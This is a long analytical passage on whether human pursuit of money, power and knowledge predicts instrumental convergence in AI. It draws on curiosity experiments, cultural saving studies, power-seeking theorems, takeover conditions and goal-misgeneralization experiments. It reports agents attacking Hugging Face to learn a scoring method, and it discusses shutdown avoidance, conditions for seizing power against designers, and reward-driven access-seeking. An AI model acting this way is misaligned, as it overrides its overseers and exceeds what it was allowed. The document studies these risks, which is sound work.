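| 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 |

In the first quiz, people should be most curious about what they know least, as Berlyne's account of novelty suggests, and in the second, about what they partly know, as Loewenstein's theory predicts.

Dubey and Griffiths tested this with 303 people, who rated 40 trivia questions and could then see any answer by waiting ten seconds. Afterwards they could earn 8 cents for each correct answer in a quiz on ten of the questions. Some learned beforehand that the quiz questions would be a random selection, and they mostly looked up the answers they were least sure of. Others learned that questions they had felt confident about were more likely to appear, and they mostly looked up answers they were moderately sure of.

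### A drive that follows usefulness

People in that experiment changed what they looked up as soon as they heard how the quiz would work, which is good evidence of planning. But they were studying for a quiz that paid money, so the experiment can't show that curiosity works the same way without a reward.

Dubey and Griffiths deliberately leave open whether curiosity comes from inside or serves an outside goal. A student who hopes to become a mathematician may be curious about calculus because she has worked out that she will need it, or because she has a drive that grows stronger when something seems important. Either way, she will be more curious about calculus than a student who expects never to use it, so we can't tell which explanation is right just by observing that people are more curious about useful things.

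Even a roundworm with 302 neurons takes the usefulness of information into account. Kidd and Hayden describe how *C. elegans*, when it reaches a new patch, searches nearby for about 15 minutes and then sets off in long, directed movements. This brings it more food in the long run than heading straight for the smell would, because it also learns where the food is. A network of three neurons could probably control this behaviour, so the worm doesn't need to plan.

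We can tell the two explanations apart when people know that the information is useless. Dubey and Griffiths call British detective shows "the donuts of curiosity". It would be very valuable to know which of your acquaintances was a murderer, and good acting imitates that situation well enough to make viewers want the answer, even though they know nobody has died. If they were curious only because they expected to use the answer, that knowledge should end their curiosity, but they keep watching. Their curiosity seems to respond to signs that information is useful, even when they know it isn't.

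This flexibility also makes the theory hard to test unless somebody measures *p* separately, because Dubey and Griffiths can explain curiosity about something useless by saying that people overestimated *p*. The theory also doesn't explain why many people avoid finding out whether they have HIV, even when the test is free and takes no extra effort. The result could affect their treatment, so a planner would want it, and so would someone with a simple appetite for knowledge. Those who avoid it may be protecting themselves from bad news, like the participants who preferred to look up the smaller loss.

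### When the purpose lapses

Much learning stops when it is no longer useful. A law student studying the rules of evidence for an exam may never open the book again if she decides to become a chef. An army stops watching a bridge once it decides to cross the river elsewhere, and a company that drops a product cancels the market research for it. A researcher on the project might carry on at home out of interest, but the company no longer needs the answer. These are ordinary cases of outcome devaluation, and we would expect them if people wanted the knowledge only as a means to other goals.

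Planners should also want information more when they have longer to use it. Suppose your usual restaurant is worth 6 an evening, and a new one is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0. On your last evening in town, the usual one is the better choice, because the new one is worth only 5 on average. With two evenings left, you could try the new one first and then go to whichever is better. That plan is worth 5 + (½ × 10 + ½ × 6) = 13 on average, compared with 12 for two visits to the usual place. Kidd and Hayden report that people do explore more when they have more choices left to make.

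In another experiment, people chose among pictures that paid different amounts. They had to try the pictures to find out how much each paid, and they chose unfamiliar ones more often, although familiarity had no special meaning in the task. People therefore seem to combine planned exploration with a liking for novelty. The claim that people come to want money, power and knowledge by planning (Premise 2) is plausible for knowledge that takes years of study or a large budget to get, but much less plausible for things people look up on a whim.

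### Paying a machine to explore

Engineers often build a preference for novelty into artificial learners, because a learner that follows reward alone may keep repeating the first action that brings any reward. Suppose lever A always gives a reward of 1, lever B always gives 5, and a learner starts by valuing both at 0. If it tries A first, it never tries B, because it now values A more than B.

A *novelty bonus* can prevent this. Suppose the learner adds 2/√(*n* + 1) to its estimate of each lever's value, where *n* is how often it has pulled that lever. B scores 2 until the learner tries it. After four pulls, A scores 1 + 2/√5, or about 1.89, so the learner tries B and discovers its reward of 5. A lever's bonus shrinks with every pull, so later choices depend mostly on the levers' rewards.

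Simple bonuses can also misdirect a learner. *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity* notes that a child who attended only to the most surprising things might get stuck on something random, such as the pattern of raindrops. A machine that earns a bonus for whatever it can't predict has the same problem. Some engineers therefore reward improvement in predictions instead, so that the learner loses interest in things it can't learn to predict.

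The success of novelty bonuses shows that exploring helps with many different tasks, and it fits the idea that human curiosity began as a drive in ancestors that couldn't yet plan. But an artificial learner with a novelty bonus explores because its designers worked out that knowledge is useful and added the bonus. Its exploring is therefore not evidence that machines with other goals will come to want knowledge by planning.

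## How much of the wish to accumulate is learned from one's culture?

Children can copy useful habits from adults without working out what the habits are for, much as a machine gets its novelty bonus from its designers. A girl whose grandmother kept every jar may fill her own cupboards with jars forty years later, although she has no plans for them and no inborn desire to collect them.

### How a habit of saving could spread

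Children usually can't tell which of an adult's habits made that adult successful, so they may copy all of them. A boy who admires the richest farmer in the village may copy both his thrift and the kind of hat he wears.

Suppose one adult in ten saves. Each child looks at two adults picked at random and copies their habit if they agree. If only one of them saves, the child copies whichever is richer, and that is the saver 60% of the time. If *p* is the share of savers, then in the next generation

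new *p* = *p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*) × 0.6

The share of savers in the village rises from 10% to 11.8% in one generation and to just over half in twelve, even if nobody there knows what saving is for.

Once most people save, they may punish those who don't, for instance by refusing to lend to spendthrifts or marry them. A child who grows up in such a society may learn that decent people save, even if the child never learns about the penalties.

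Villages that save may also replace villages that don't. After a bad harvest, a village with full barns can feed its own people and take in hungry families from neighbouring villages, whose children then grow up with its habits. This is a selection pressure, because saving spreads through its results, but it acts on customs instead of genes. It can work within a few centuries, so it could have produced a liking for money itself, which natural selection has not had time to do.

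A custom can also spread without being useful. If a village prospers because of its fertile soil, its neighbours may still copy its thrift and style of dress. Conquerors can impose their customs by force.

### The second knife

Some societies make it very hard to accumulate anything. The Hadza of northern Tanzania live by hunting and gathering, move camp every four to six weeks and store no food. According to *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect* (Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues, 2014), a Hadza with two knives can expect people who have less to demand the spare one. Someone who wanted wealth and planned ahead wouldn't collect knives in such a camp, so the lack of wealth there doesn't show that nobody wants it.

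Apicella and colleagues tested whether the Hadza overvalue what they already own. Some camps are near the village of Mangola, where the number of tourist cars in the high season rose from about one a week in 1995 to between 10 and 20 in 2010. Tourists rarely visit the other camps, which can take days of off-road driving to find.

The 91 participants came from eight camps, with 46 people from the exposed camps and 45 from the isolated ones. Each received a packet of biscuits and could swap it for a different packet, then had the same choice with two lighters. The experimenter decided at random which item each person started with, so people who didn't overvalue their own things should have swapped about half the time. Those in the isolated camps swapped 53% of the time, and those in the exposed camps only 25%.

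People who were more attached to their possessions might have moved to the exposed camps, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap, since only 3.8% of social ties among people in three exposed camps and two isolated camps across the lake linked the two sides. Familiarity with the items is also unlikely to explain it, because the shops in Mangola didn't sell those lighters or biscuits. In an appendix, Apicella and colleagues explain that they offered the swaps in private, as part of the researcher's parting gifts, so participants did not choose in front of their neighbours.

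The result makes it hard to argue that people are born with a bias that appears whatever their surroundings. But the sample was small, and the margin of error for the isolated camps ran from 43% to 64%, so people there may have had a mild bias. The tourists also brought several changes at once, including trade, new goods and the chance to watch Westerners, and Apicella and colleagues can't tell which mattered.

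They also suggest that the bias could be ancient, and that the Hadza way of life suppresses it. A person who expects to lose any spare lighter may not care much which lighter he has. Some experiments have found the bias in capuchin monkeys and chimpanzees, although the results are mixed and some of the animals had learned to trade tokens in a laboratory. Trade doesn't always strengthen the bias, since one study found that experienced sports card dealers didn't have it.

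The Hadza near Mangola now make extra bows and arrows to sell to tourists, which is a better clue to whether the Hadza want to acquire more. They took up this new way of earning money quickly, as we would expect of people who plan or who copy neighbours who plan.

### Did Protestants learn to love money?

*The Economic Effects of the Protestant Reformation* (Cantoni, 2015) tested the most famous theory of how a culture can teach people to accumulate wealth. The sociologist Max Weber had noticed that Protestants in Baden, in south-west Germany, earned more than Catholics. He argued that Calvinism, a branch of Protestantism which teaches that God has already decided whom to save, led believers to treat work and making money as a vocation and an end in itself. If he was right, a religious doctrine gave people a new final goal. Weber thought this attitude to work and money was central to the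 beginnings of modern capitalism, but that industrial societies no longer needed its religious basis.

Comparing Protestants with Catholics can be misleading if ambitious people choose to become Protestants. But most people in Germany had no choice, because a treaty of 1555 let each prince impose his religion on his subjects. Princes near Wittenberg, where Martin Luther taught, were more likely to become Protestant. They could expect help from Saxony, the powerful Protestant state around the town, if the emperor attacked them. Researchers can therefore use a place's distance from Wittenberg to predict its religion and estimate how religion affected wealth, as long as distance didn't affect wealth in other ways.

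Becker and Woessmann (2009), in *Was Weber Wrong?*, used this method on counties in late nineteenth-century Prussia. They found that Protestantism made counties more prosperous, but that literacy could account for most of the difference. Luther had urged people to read the Bible for themselves, and those who learned to do so could also read manuals and contracts.

Cantoni followed 272 cities of the Holy Roman Empire from 1300 to 1900, using population as a measure of prosperity. Protestant and Catholic cities grew at almost the same rate, and Calvinist territories did no better than the rest. Becker and Woessmann studied mostly rural counties during industrialisation, and literacy was already fairly high in Catholic cities before 1800, so Cantoni's result doesn't directly contradict theirs.

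Cantoni found no evidence that Catholic cities kept up with their Protestant neighbours by copying them. If they had, Protestant cities should have pulled ahead only where there were few Catholic cities nearby, and the data did not show that pattern.

City populations and county wealth are poor measures of what people wanted. A comment on Becker and Woessmann's *Was Weber Wrong?*, published under the same title, notes that their paper leaves open whether a distinct Protestant work ethic ever existed. Some Protestants may have come to value money-making for itself without making their cities grow faster. Cantoni also mentions a survey in which Catholics were more likely than Protestants to teach their children thrift. The survey comes closer to measuring the norm, but it dates from about a century after Weber wrote, and he expected the religious influence to fade.

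### What immigrants' children inherit

The saving habits of immigrants' children are more direct evidence. A woman born in Frankfurt to Turkish parents has the same banks, taxes and state pension as a neighbour born to Italian parents. If the two still save differently, in line with the habits of their parents' countries, the institutions they share can't explain the difference.

The first well-known study of this kind, *Are There Cultural Effects on Saving?* (Carroll, Rhee and Rhee, 1994), compared immigrants to Canada and found no evidence that culture affected how much they saved. But its data identified only four large regions of origin, such as North-West Europe, so thrifty and free-spending countries in the same region could have cancelled each other out. A later study of immigrants to the United States, *Does Cultural Origin Affect Saving Behavior?*, found that saving did differ by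 country of origin, but not in line with national saving rates, and immigrants from high-saving Asian countries saved no more than others.

Later studies with better data did find a link between culture and saving. In *The cultural origin of saving behavior*, Costa-Font, Giuliano and Ozcan (2018) studied immigrants to the United Kingdom, their children and their grandchildren. They compared how much people saved each month with the national saving rate in their family's country of origin. When that rate was one standard deviation (a measure of how spread out values are) higher, immigrants saved 0.051 standard deviations more, their children 0.040 and their grandchildren 0.025. These effects are small, and the one for grandchildren was no longer statistically significant after further adjustments.

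National saving rates are a crude measure of a cultural norm, because they often include saving by companies and governments. Fuchs-Schündeln, Masella and Paule-Paludkiewicz (2020), in *Cultural Determinants of Household Saving Behavior*, got unreliable results from these rates, so they relied mainly on surveys of what people in each country valued. One survey asked whether thrift was an important quality for children to learn, and another asked how important wealth was as a guiding principle in life. Their main sample was 1,391 households in Germany whose heads came from immigrant families. Most of these heads were German-born children of immigrants.

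These households saved 7.7% of their income on average. Those with roots in a country at the 75th percentile for thrift saved 1.3 percentage points more than those with roots in a country at the 25th. The difference was 0.9 points when countries were ranked by the value they place on wealth. Fuchs-Schündeln and colleagues controlled for income, education and family size, among other things.

A German-born daughter may therefore keep saving even though her parents' reason for it no longer applies to her. For example, her father may have saved because his country had no reliable pension, and taught her that sensible people put money aside, but she can expect a German pension. She might instead be saving to help relatives abroad, but Fuchs-Schündeln and colleagues got the same results when they counted money sent abroad as saving.

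### Thrifty migrants, rich parents and genes

These results could be misleading if thrifty countries send out unusually thrifty emigrants. Fuchs-Schündeln and colleagues compared immigrants' saving with the average in their home countries, and found no sign that immigrants from thrifty countries exceeded their national average by more than other immigrants did. This is only a rough check, since someone who moves to Germany may save more just because wages are higher there.

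**Family wealth** is harder to exclude as an explanation. Thrifty parents have more to give their children, and a son whose parents bought him a flat can save what he would have spent on rent, though he may also see less need to save. The German study compared households with similar incomes but didn't allow for gifts and inheritances in its main analysis. Costa-Font and colleagues allowed for the father's education, a rough sign of the family's means, and the link among immigrants' children remained.

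Parents also pass on genes. Fuchs-Schündeln and colleagues cite a study of Swedish twins in which genes explained about a third of the variation in saving. That figure concerns differences among Swedes, so it can't explain why people with Turkish and Italian parents differ. The decline across three generations in Britain doesn't show whether culture or genes are responsible either, since both become more mixed when immigrants' descendants marry outside the group.

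One finding from Germany does support a cultural explanation. Immigrants saved more if they came from countries where people put more weight on future rewards. Among their children, this held only for those who spoke their parents' language well. Children inherit their parents' genes whether or not they speak the language, although those who speak it well may also be closer to their parents in other ways.

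The evidence supports a modest effect of culture. The gap of 1.3 percentage points between households of thrifty and less thrifty origin is about a sixth of their average saving rate. But the children had grown up among Germans, which would have weakened their parents' influence. Comparisons between cultures also can't detect a norm that all of them share, so culture could matter much more than these differences suggest.

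### Why do norms of accumulation take hold?

If nothing in human nature favours accumulation, many people may still learn to value it because the norm is useful. A village that stores grain will outlast one that burns its surplus every autumn, even if its people enjoy storing grain no more than burning it. Adults who see the advantage will also teach the norm more willingly.

Evolved desires may also contribute to the wish to accumulate. Two-year-olds resist losing their toys, so it is easier to teach a child to keep things than to give them away. The Hadza demand for spare knives also suggests that people want more than they have, but knives are so useful that planning could explain the demand too.

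If human nature favours accumulation, immigrants' thrifty habits should last longer in a new country than free-spending ones. The immigrant studies could help test this, but Costa-Font and colleagues fitted a single trend to all countries, so their results don't show whether the two kinds of habit fade at different speeds.

Cultural norms weaken the human evidence for premise 2, the claim that people come to want money, power and knowledge by planning. If the doctor, the missionary and the gambler all learned from the same society that sensible people accumulate, their agreement is one piece of evidence rather than three, as it would be if they shared an inherited appetite. A language model trained on that society's books might pick up the norm too. Norms that arose separately in many societies would be better evidence that accumulation is useful, but trade, conquest and missionary work have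 mixed cultures so thoroughly that separate origins are hard to count.

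## If people pursue these means by planning, will capable AI planners do the same?

Even if norms and drives explain very little, and the doctor, the missionary and the gambler each worked out that money would help them, a capable AI system could plan as well as they do and still not pursue money or power. Carlsmith gives the example of a system with ten minutes to finish a coding task. Hacking into extra computers might help in principle, but the system may not have time. So AI planners would follow the human pattern only if they also resembled people in what they want and in the situations they face.

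### When is power worth the trouble?

Getting power takes time, and so does using it. Suppose a system can make one useful thing a day, or spend 30 days gathering resources and then make two a day. Either way, it will have made 60 things by day 60, so it makes more by gathering resources first only if the deadline is later than that. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a system that wants only to bring you milk from the shop as soon as possible, and stopping to gather resources would delay the milk.

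The goal also has to be one that a small amount of resources can't satisfy. A system that keeps a greenhouse warm needs a heater, and perhaps a spare. If each heater fails on one night in a hundred, independently of the others, one spare cuts the risk of a cold night from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, and a second cuts it to 1 in a million. Unless heaters cost very little, the system will soon stop buying them. A system whose goal is to build as many greenhouses as possible can always use more resources.

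Power over others is useful only if they might help or get in the way, so a solitary orangutan has little reason to dominate anyone. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who would all accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested. Each of them has complete power over the pizza, and nobody needs to take it from the rest. If they want different toppings and refuse to give way, one of them can be sure of getting her choice only if the others can't stop her. Rivals therefore make power more useful but also harder to get, because they resist.

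Even when nobody resists, the drawbacks of pursuing a useful means can outweigh its benefits. Gallow writes that being a billionaire might help him pursue his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. Some people have suggested to him that such drawbacks would be much smaller for a superintelligent system. He replies that a drawback is just something an agent doesn't want, so this assumes something about the system's desires. His reply works well for drawbacks such as a dislike of stealing, but it is less convincing for time and the risk of failure, since a more capable system can get rich faster and fail less often whatever it wants.

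### One option or three

Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent gives each a value picked at random between 0 and 1. The agent can either settle for outcome 1 or wait and choose whichever it likes best of the other three. Each outcome is equally likely to be the best of the four, so waiting is better for 75% of value assignments. Even without knowing what the agent wants, we can predict that it will probably keep its options open.

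Now suppose that waiting costs *c*. The share of value assignments for which it is still better is

¾ − *c* + *c*⁴/4

| Cost of waiting | Share for which waiting is better |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 27% |
| 0.75 | 8% |

The problem remains with more options. With 99 outcomes open instead of three, waiting is better 99% of the time if it doesn't reduce the value obtained, but only 49% of the time if it reduces that value by 0.5. Half the time, outcome 1 is already worth more than 0.5, so no other outcome can be better by enough to make up for the loss.

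An agent that is easy to satisfy also has less reason to wait. Suppose it treats all outcomes worth more than 0.5 as equally good. Even if waiting has no downside, this agent prefers waiting under only about 44% of value assignments. With a threshold of 0.1, the figure is about 10%. In most of the other cases it has no preference, so the slightest downside to waiting would make it settle.

Heylighen objects that arguments for instrumental convergence tend to be about an agent with one overriding goal, whereas evolved creatures have many values. This objection doesn't undermine the example, because an agent with many values can still combine them into one score for each outcome. But its other values can count against what it would have to do to gain power, just as scruples about robbery count against stealing money.

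### What Turner and colleagues proved

Waiting is usually better even if values aren't spread evenly between 0 and 1. Any four different values can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and settling is best in only the 6 that give outcome 1 the highest value. In each of those 6, swapping the value of outcome 1 with that of another outcome makes waiting best.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this reasoning into theorems. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, gets a reward that depends on its state, and always acts optimally. They measure the power a state gives by how well an agent starting there could do, on average, across many possible sets of rewards. They say an action "tends" to be best if it is best under most ways of assigning the same rewards to different states.

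One of their theorems covers choices like the one between settling and waiting. Suppose the futures that follow one action include a copy of the futures that follow another, so that relabelling some states would make them match. If the agent can't reach those states any other way, the action with more possible futures tends to be best and to give more power, however much or little the agent cares about the future. But exact copies are rare, because the two routes must match step by step.

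Another theorem applies more widely, but only to an agent that cares only about its average reward over an endless future. Such an agent tends to end up in whichever part of its world offers more ways to spend that future. If shutdown leaves the agent in one state forever, avoiding shutdown is best under most sets of rewards. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player. They ignore the usual score and consider all sorts of rewards. Under most of them, the player should avoid the ghosts, because dying leads to a single final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open.

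This theorem excludes two of the obstacles to seeking power. The agent's goal extends endlessly into the future, and the agent averages its results over that whole future, so temporary losses don't matter. The theorem is therefore weak evidence about a system that has a deadline or has to give up something lasting to gain power.

Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that in most real tasks the agent can observe only part of the situation, and that AI systems rarely learn the best possible behaviour in complex settings. They expect their main conclusions to carry over to these cases, but they haven't proved it. They conjecture, again without proof, that agents which care enough about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

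Even for a perfect agent, the action that gives more power isn't always the best one. Suppose a long road leads to three towns and a shorter road leads to only two of them. If the towns have random values between 0 and 1, the best town on the long road is worth 0.75 on average, compared with about 0.67 on the short road. But a traveller should take the long road only when the third town is the best, which happens one time in three, because otherwise the short road reaches the best town sooner. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a formal case with the same figures.

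### How much can we predict about an unknown agent?

Gallow tests the thesis on an imaginary superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are a random sample of all possible desires. If she faces a single choice between two acts with different consequences, she is equally likely to prefer either.

When Sia has three or more acts to choose from, she is more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. Suppose she can choose outcome A, outcome B, or a coin toss between outcomes C and D, and each outcome has a random value between 0 and 1. The coin toss is worth the average of C and D, so its value is seldom very high or very low. The coin toss is her best choice about 29% of the time, compared with about 35% each for A and B.

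Gallow finds that Sia also leans towards keeping her present desires and towards choices that leave her more options later. The agent that waits to choose among three outcomes is an example of the second tendency. But he finds no general tendency to protect her life, improve her mind or acquire resources. Improving her mind might even leave more to chance, because Sia can't tell what she would decide afterwards.

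Sia's random desires cover everything about the world, including how she gets a result. She may want to calculate the digits of π and also dislike taking any time away from the calculation, in which case she won't stop to gather resources. Companies want to build very different systems. An owner who asks a system to increase profits mostly cares about the profits, and money helps with many goals of that kind. Gallow's results therefore suggest that being good at planning isn't enough to produce instrumental convergence, which also depends on the agent's goals.

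Thorstad objects to counting options at all. Suppose we replace an AI system's shutdown state with *Dreamland*, a large network of states that the system can never leave and in which it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, Turner and colleagues' reasoning implies that going there is best under most sets of rewards. In that case, we could make AI systems safe by offering them Dreamland. A sensible agent would presumably see little difference between the many ways of counting sheep, but then we can infer little about what it will do from the number of options.

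The same trick works on the choice between settling and waiting. If we split outcome 1 into 97 slightly different versions, settling offers 97 of the 100 options. It now looks better 97% of the time, although nothing important has changed.

Thorstad also doubts that we learn much about an agent from what it would do if we rearranged its values. He gives a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping those numbers would make him a robber, but it isn't just luck that he has them the right way round. He could also blackmail or murder her. Once these options are added, most arrangements of his values would make him a criminal, but he is no more likely to commit a crime. For similar reasons, he expects a superintelligent system with reasonable training to have good values.

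Turner and colleagues accept that designers don't choose rewards at random, but they think it may be hard to choose rewards that create no bad incentives. Their theorems don't cover training, so they can't show how hard it is. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) measures such behaviour during training and treats the thesis as conditional. It concludes that the critics have changed what researchers need to show but haven't removed the safety concern.

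### Power that almost any goal would favour

Tarsney defends a more limited version of the thesis. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose a position that lets it do everything another position does, and more. Almost any goal will favour a position that improves the agent's prospects in every direction. Extra money or computing power can come close to doing this, although real resources rarely help with everything.

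Free information can't take options away, because an agent can always ignore it and act as it would have done without it. The AI evaluation organisation METR describes an apparent case of AI systems seeking information for a task in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). It reports that OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test, seemingly mainly to understand how the scoring worked.

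Most real choices involve giving something up, which may make it impossible to say which option gives more power. Suppose an agent faces four outcomes and can choose between two abilities. One ability lets it rule out one outcome, leaving an equal chance of each of the others. The other lets it raise the chance of one outcome to ½, leaving a chance of ⅙ for each of the rest. The table shows how likely each ability is to bring about an outcome that the agent likes.

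| | Rule out one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that likes three of the four | 100% | 83% |
| Agent that likes only one | 33% | 50% |

An agent that is easy to please wants to prevent the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants to make the one good outcome likelier. Unless we know which kind an agent is, we can't predict its choice by asking which ability is more powerful. Tarsney proves that every measure of power has this problem in some cases.

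The problem shrinks as an agent gets closer to absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever an agent's goal, no position is better than absolute power, since it could then always get what it wants most. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. An agent with a good chance of getting it will usually be tempted to try, unless its prospects are already very good or the attempt would require giving up too much. But if many AI systems and people keep one another in check, as people do today, instrumental convergence may be of fairly little use in predicting what any one of them will do.

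### When would breaking the rules pay?

Carlsmith, who relied on instrumental convergence in his 2022 report, now says that he left the idea too vague in some of his earlier work. He sets out three groups of conditions that an AI system would normally have to meet before it sought power against its designers' wishes:

- **Agency.** The system makes plans using a picture of the world, acts on them and sticks to them. It also has to consider seeking power as one of its options.
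- **Motivation.** It cares about what happens in the world, and over a long enough period to get power and use it.
- **Incentives.** Seeking power is its best option once it has taken everything it cares about into account.

Carlsmith expects AI systems to meet the conditions on agency by default, because companies want systems that can run a business or carry out a week-long coding project. Many useful tasks need only a short time horizon, but some, such as helping a company grow over five years, need a longer one. He is much less sure about incentives, which he explains with the example of an employee who is thinking of hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of succeeding, in which case she would get $10 million but have to live on the run.

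In a simplified version of his framework, she should try it if

*p* × *A* − (1 − *p*) × *F* − *I* > *S*

Here *p* is her chance of success, *A* is how much she values the money and the life that comes with it, *F* is how bad failure would be, *I* is how much she dislikes lying and stealing, and *S* is how satisfied she is with her present life. Suppose *A* is 70, *F* is 100, *I* is 10 and *S* is 40. With an even chance of success, the theft is worth 35 − 50 − 10 = −25, so she stays honest. If she is 99% sure of success, it is worth about 58, which is more than 40, so she steals. But if she dislikes lying and stealing more, so that *I* is 30, the theft is worth only about 38 at the same odds, and she prefers her job.

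Money would be useful to her in all three cases, so we can't predict from its usefulness alone whether she will steal. That also depends on her chance of success and her scruples. Carlsmith therefore thinks we can make AI systems safer by shaping both their options and their motives, much as people prevent crime by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong.

Carlsmith thinks the older arguments about AI seem simpler because they often imagine a system that could take over the world easily and in many different ways. Such a system faces little risk of failure, and if it dislikes lying, it may find a route to power without lies. Even a small benefit from ruling the world could then be enough to motivate a takeover, provided the system prefers ruling to its best alternative. Carlsmith considers this situation disturbingly plausible if AI improves very fast, but far from certain,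 because other powerful systems would probably exist by then and could help to stop it.

### What do human planners add?

The theorems describe perfect planners, but no known planner is perfect. People misjudge their chances and see only part of their situation, yet they still discover that money is useful. Some people whose currency had collapsed wanted dollars before they had ever spent one. This is evidence that a planner doesn't need to be perfect to find generic means. Turner and colleagues expected this but couldn't prove it.

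Human planners usually have reasons to look far ahead. They live for decades and need food every day, so their goals are never finally met, and they compete with other people for the same houses and jobs. An AI system that a company starts for one short task and then deletes has no later needs to prepare for. The human evidence is a better guide to a system that runs a business for years, with competitors and no upper limit on profit, because its situation is much more like that of the doctor who wants to open clinics.

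AI systems will have some needs in common too, just as the doctor, the missionary and the gambler all need money for food. Every system runs on computers and uses electricity, so systems with different goals might compete for both. But a system needs to secure its own supply only if it cares about what happens later and can't rely on its owners to provide it.

Most people who want more money don't rob banks, partly because they might get caught and partly because they think robbery is wrong. We can't tell from their behavior how much each reason contributes. If the risk of getting caught is the main reason, a very capable AI system that faces little such risk could behave much worse than most people do.

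Human behaviour is least informative about near-absolute power. Even emperors had to rely on soldiers and officials who could turn against them, so no human planner has had an easy, safe chance to control everything. Thorstad may be right that most people would dislike ruling the world, but hardly anyone has had to choose whether to do it.

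## If people pursue them from drives, does AI training create similar pressures?

If people seek money, power and knowledge because natural selection gave them the desire, their behaviour is weak evidence of what a planner without that history would do. It could still help predict what AI systems will do if training gives them similar desires. Zador and LeCun argued in 2019 that AI systems have no survival instinct because they never went through natural selection. But training is also a selection pressure, since it strengthens whatever behaviour gets good results.

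### How a reward strengthens the steps before it

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task many times and gets a score, called the reward, for each attempt. The training program adjusts the numbers inside the system, its *parameters*, to make the actions in its better attempts more likely. It usually does this for every action in an attempt, because the score doesn't show which ones helped.

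Take a system that gets 1 point for repairing a company's software and nothing for failing. It can begin by asking for administrator access, which raises its chance of success from 40% to 80%. Let *x* be its leaning towards asking, so that it asks with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). Under one standard training rule, an attempt changes *x* on average by

*α* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (0.8 − 0.4)

Suppose the learning rate *α* is 1 and the system starts by asking half the time. After one average attempt, *x* rises from 0 to 0.1 and the chance of asking rises from 50% to about 52.5%. After about 60 attempts the chance is about 95%, although nobody rewarded the system for asking.

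The system may now ask for access because it predicts that access will help with the repair, or it may tend to ask for access whatever the job. As long as access keeps helping, both earn the same score, so training on that score can't reinforce one over the other. Training on thousands of tasks in which access, money or information helps could therefore strengthen a general tendency to pursue them.

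### Training and natural selection compared

| | Natural selection | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Inherited traits, from one individual to another | Attempts at a task, usually by one system |
| What lasts | Genes of individuals who leave more descendants | Changes to the parameters that make successful actions likelier |
| What counts as success | Surviving descendants | A score that developers choose |
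| How long an episode lasts | A lifetime, and the childhood of the next generation | Usually one task, which may take seconds or days |
| Must the individual survive and compete? | Nearly always, at least until it reproduces | Only if the task requires it |

Evolution and AI training differ in what they reward, and this difference matters most for accumulation. Extra resources nearly always helped our ancestors leave more descendants, but a system rewarded only for making a program pass its tests gains nothing by gathering more than it needs. Training that rewards profit is closer to evolution in this respect.

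Short episodes also limit what training can reward. If everything a system gathers disappears when the task ends, training never rewards it for building a reserve. Training on a year-long simulated business would reward that. And although no system dies in training, one that is switched off halfway through a task may lose its reward, so training could strengthen behavior that avoids interruption.

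Developers usually stop changing a system's parameters before they release it. A learned value that outlived its usefulness after that would not fade through repeated disappointment, as it usually does in people. (The system might still change its behaviour within a conversation if somebody told it that the thing was useless.)

### Keys that open nothing

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives a clear example of an agent that kept pursuing a means after it stopped being useful. The agent moved through a maze containing keys and chests. It got a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In later mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent kept collecting keys it didn't need.

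The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, though half of them were useless. The game displayed the keys it already had in a corner of the screen, and sometimes the agent started trying to collect those and continued until the episode ended.

The agent behaved like Mill's miser. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn than the real goal because it found keys more often than it opened chests. They compare this to people's evolved desires for food and love. But the agent was a fairly simple network with no built-in planner, so the experiment doesn't show that a capable planner would make the same mistake.

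*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the same game to explain why training can miss the problem. With 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that likes keys for themselves behaves almost like one that wants only chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the agent that likes keys makes long detours for seven useless ones. If each detour takes 5 steps and a reward loses 1% of its value per step, the detours take 35 steps, and a chest opened after them is worth 0.99³⁵, or about 70%, of what it would have been worth without them. The agent rarely loses reward this way in mazes with few keys, so it has little chance to learn from the loss.

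In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found that episode length can matter for the same reason. Their agent gained a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which brought no points but destroyed any monster that ran into them. An agent trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around during training. In a 200-step test, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, so it ate fewer apples.

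Agents trained on 100-step episodes didn't have this problem. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random. So longer episodes don't always strengthen the pursuit of a means. These weakened it because they included a time when shields were useless.

A few such counterexamples may be enough. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. The agent learned to run to that end, and ran past the coin when it was somewhere else. When the experimenters placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent made this mistake much less often.

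A system that keeps learning can also correct itself, but it may do a lot of damage first. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. As it got better at chopping, it usually cut down every tree and then earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some. In a version where trees couldn't grow back once they were all gone, the agent drove them extinct.

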